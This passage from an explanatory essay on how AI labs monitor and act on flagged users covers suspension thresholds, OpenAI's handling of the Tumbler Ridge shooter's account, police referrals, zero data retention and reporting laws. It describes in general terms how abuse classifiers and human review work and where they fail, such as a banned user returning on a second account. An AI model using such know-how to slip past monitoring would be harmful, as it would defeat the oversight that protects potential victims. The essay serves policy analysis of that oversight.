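Suppose leaving an abusive account active does 100 units of harm, and cutting off one honest free user does 1 unit. The lab should suspend a free account if the chance of abuse is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. If the flagged key instead serves an app with 5,000 honest users, cutting it off does 5,000 units of harm, so the lab needs to be about 98% sure of abuse. A thief using a stolen key with high usage limits might do ten times as much harm, but that lowers the threshold only to about 83%.

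These numbers are invented, but they show the value of letting a lab tell end users apart. If the app's developer attaches a safety identifier to each request, the lab can suspend one user and the threshold drops back to 1%. A single flag would still be too weak to justify suspension if, as in the earlier example, only 0.2% of flagged accounts were malicious.

It can be hard to suspend only part of a hospital's access, because the hospital might use one key for drafting discharge letters, summarising records and sorting patients' messages. If the lab suspends that key overnight, staff have to do all of this by hand, and an urgent message could wait unread. The hospital can limit the damage by giving each application its own key and arranging a fallback with another provider. But if its software switches providers automatically, it may send an attacker's requests to the second provider too.

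The calculation also favours large customers. A lab that follows it will cut off individuals on much weaker evidence than it would require for companies, so it will wrongly ban honest individuals more often. A freelancer who depends on a subscription may lose a week's income, and the lab is unlikely to notice. A fast appeal process would help these users most.

### Tumbler Ridge

The most serious response is to tell the police. The best-known dispute over what a lab should do after a flag concerns OpenAI's decision not to do so in June 2025. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found and banned her ChatGPT account before the shooting.

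A ChatGPT user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, and management decided against it.

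OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, but reports word the threshold differently. The Standard quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes it as an "imminent and credible risk". A detailed plan to attack a school in eight months' time could be credible without being imminent, and so meet the first wording but not the second.

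The monitoring had worked up to this point. A classifier found the account and people read the text, so a longer log might not have changed the decision. The ban worked less well. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. O'Leary did not describe the account's contents.

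O'Leary also described changes to OpenAI's referral rules. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI can now refer a user even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and would refer the June 2025 account if it were found today. The company promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use.

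OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked when the new referral rules had taken effect. O'Leary wrote only that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago". If the rules changed before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence, provided it still had the text, but it is unclear whether it did.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026). In September, the province sued OpenAI in California, claiming that one telephone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No one can know this without knowing what the police would have done. Other lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations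 to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

A provider can also keep a log without letting the people affected see it. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the provincial government the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

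### More referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will also let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and may temporarily pause accounts where this happens repeatedly. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

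Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the figure, so these referrals could be most of the serious cases or a small part of them. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. To be useful, it should include how many accounts reviewers considered, how often police found a real threat, and how many referrals were mistaken.

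Geist argues for more transparency instead of more police reporting. The risk of wrong referrals is a good reason to take that argument seriously. If a service has 500 million users and wrongly refers one in 100,000 of them each year, police will investigate 5,000 innocent people. Referrals may also discourage some people who want help with violent thoughts from talking about them. But greater transparency would not have alerted anyone to Van Rootselaar's account, unless public pressure had already made OpenAI lower its threshold for referrals.

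A lower threshold also gives reviewers more to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to check. Even if a lab keeps every chat, it may not find the relevant one until after an attack if it has too few reviewers.

In a Florida case, a referral from OpenAI led to an arrest. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May 2026, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, and officers checked on the woman, who had kept screenshots of threats he had sent her. Police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including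 aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

The length of the record mattered here. An officer who read the messages thought they showed repeated rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. A single message on its own could have been venting, and a 30-day log would have covered only about half of the two months.

### The same threats under zero data retention

Neither of these people could have had ZDR on a personal ChatGPT account. The closest equivalent would be a companion app that a company builds on OpenAI's API under ZDR. If Van Rootselaar had used such an app, OpenAI's classifier could still have flagged her messages, and OpenAI could have blocked the replies or suspended her safety identifier. But OpenAI's staff could not have read the conversation, so the dozen employees would have had only a category, and perhaps a severity, to discuss.

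They probably wouldn't have had her name either. A hashed safety identifier doesn't reveal one, so the police would have had to get her identity from the app company. That company might have her name and the full text, but it might also have only five employees, none with experience judging threats.

Under its ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) terms, Anthropic would have had more to review, since it may keep flagged text. Its reviewers could have read the worst messages, though perhaps not the ones around them. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), any alert would go to the customer. Anthropic has described EFS mainly as a way to catch cyber and biological misuse and runaway agents, so it is unclear whether a threat to shoot someone would produce an alert.

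A company can reasonably want ZDR for contracts or source code. ZDR is much harder to defend for an app where strangers confide in a chatbot, unless the company keeps its own record and has someone ready to call the police.

### What the law requires

US law generally allows a provider to give a user's messages to the authorities if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but does not require it to. The decision about Van Rootselaar's account was therefore largely OpenAI's. After the shooting, Canada's justice minister said the government would regulate if OpenAI did not make changes. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* reports that, according to the AI minister, Altman then agreed to several further steps, including on notifying police.

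The duties that do exist mostly cover other events.

| Law | What the provider must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law on child abuse material | Apparent child sexual abuse material that it knows about | As soon as reasonably possible | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
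| New York's RAISE Act | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including deaths and major disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for an initial report under the voluntary code of practice | Duty in force since August 2025, with EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |

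The duty to report child abuse material produces by far the most reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. In the following quarter, OpenAI made about 200 police referrals over violence. Software can match a known image against a database, but a person has to assess a threat. Providers do not have to search for child abuse material, but once they report it, they must preserve the report's contents for a year, even under ZDR.

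Detection can still depend on the access tier. Anthropic says it compares images uploaded to its "first-party products" with databases of known abuse material. Claude on Amazon Bedrock is not one of these products, so checking there depends on Amazon.

Apart from incidents such as loss of control of a model, SB 53 mainly covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model. Neither the Tumbler Ridge shooting nor the theft of the clinics' passwords would qualify. The EU's definition is broader, because a single death can count if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. But the EU duty generally begins after the harm, so it would not have required a warning in June 2025 either.

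The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life, including one that is likely to happen. It is unclear whether a private chat with a model makes its provider a hosting service.

These duties apply to what a provider knows or discovers, regardless of what the customer pays, and they don't require a lab to keep ordinary prompts. A lab that stores less will therefore discover and report fewer incidents without breaking the law. Legislators could fix this without banning zero data retention, for example by requiring labs to test how many staged incidents they detect in each tier.

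### Who should investigate

The lab can compare many customers and has specialists who see attacks every day, while the customer knows its own staff and what work it has authorised.

Both the lab and its customer have reasons to stay quiet, so neither should be treated as a neutral judge. A software company may not want to tell the clinics that its paying user attacked them. A lab may worry about headlines, as the lawsuits against OpenAI allege. The customer should lead the investigation if it is the victim or if one of its employees is the suspect. The lab should lead if the customer itself is the suspect or the attack spans several customers, and it needs enough access to do so.

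People outside the lab and its customer are the easiest to overlook. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Someone who could read the prompts and outputs from such an attack could list the organisations to warn. Under customer-held monitoring, the lab would have to rely on its customer to make that list and to contact organisations the customer may never have dealt with.

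When monitoring software finds a severe attack, it could automatically extract the names of the targets and send only those to a national computer emergency team, which would warn them. False positives would do relatively little harm, because an organisation that had ordered a security test would recognise it. Automatic alerts would not work for threats against a person, because a mistaken one could send armed police to someone's home. A human has to read those messages first, and under zero data retention (ZDR) the reviewer usually has to work for the customer.
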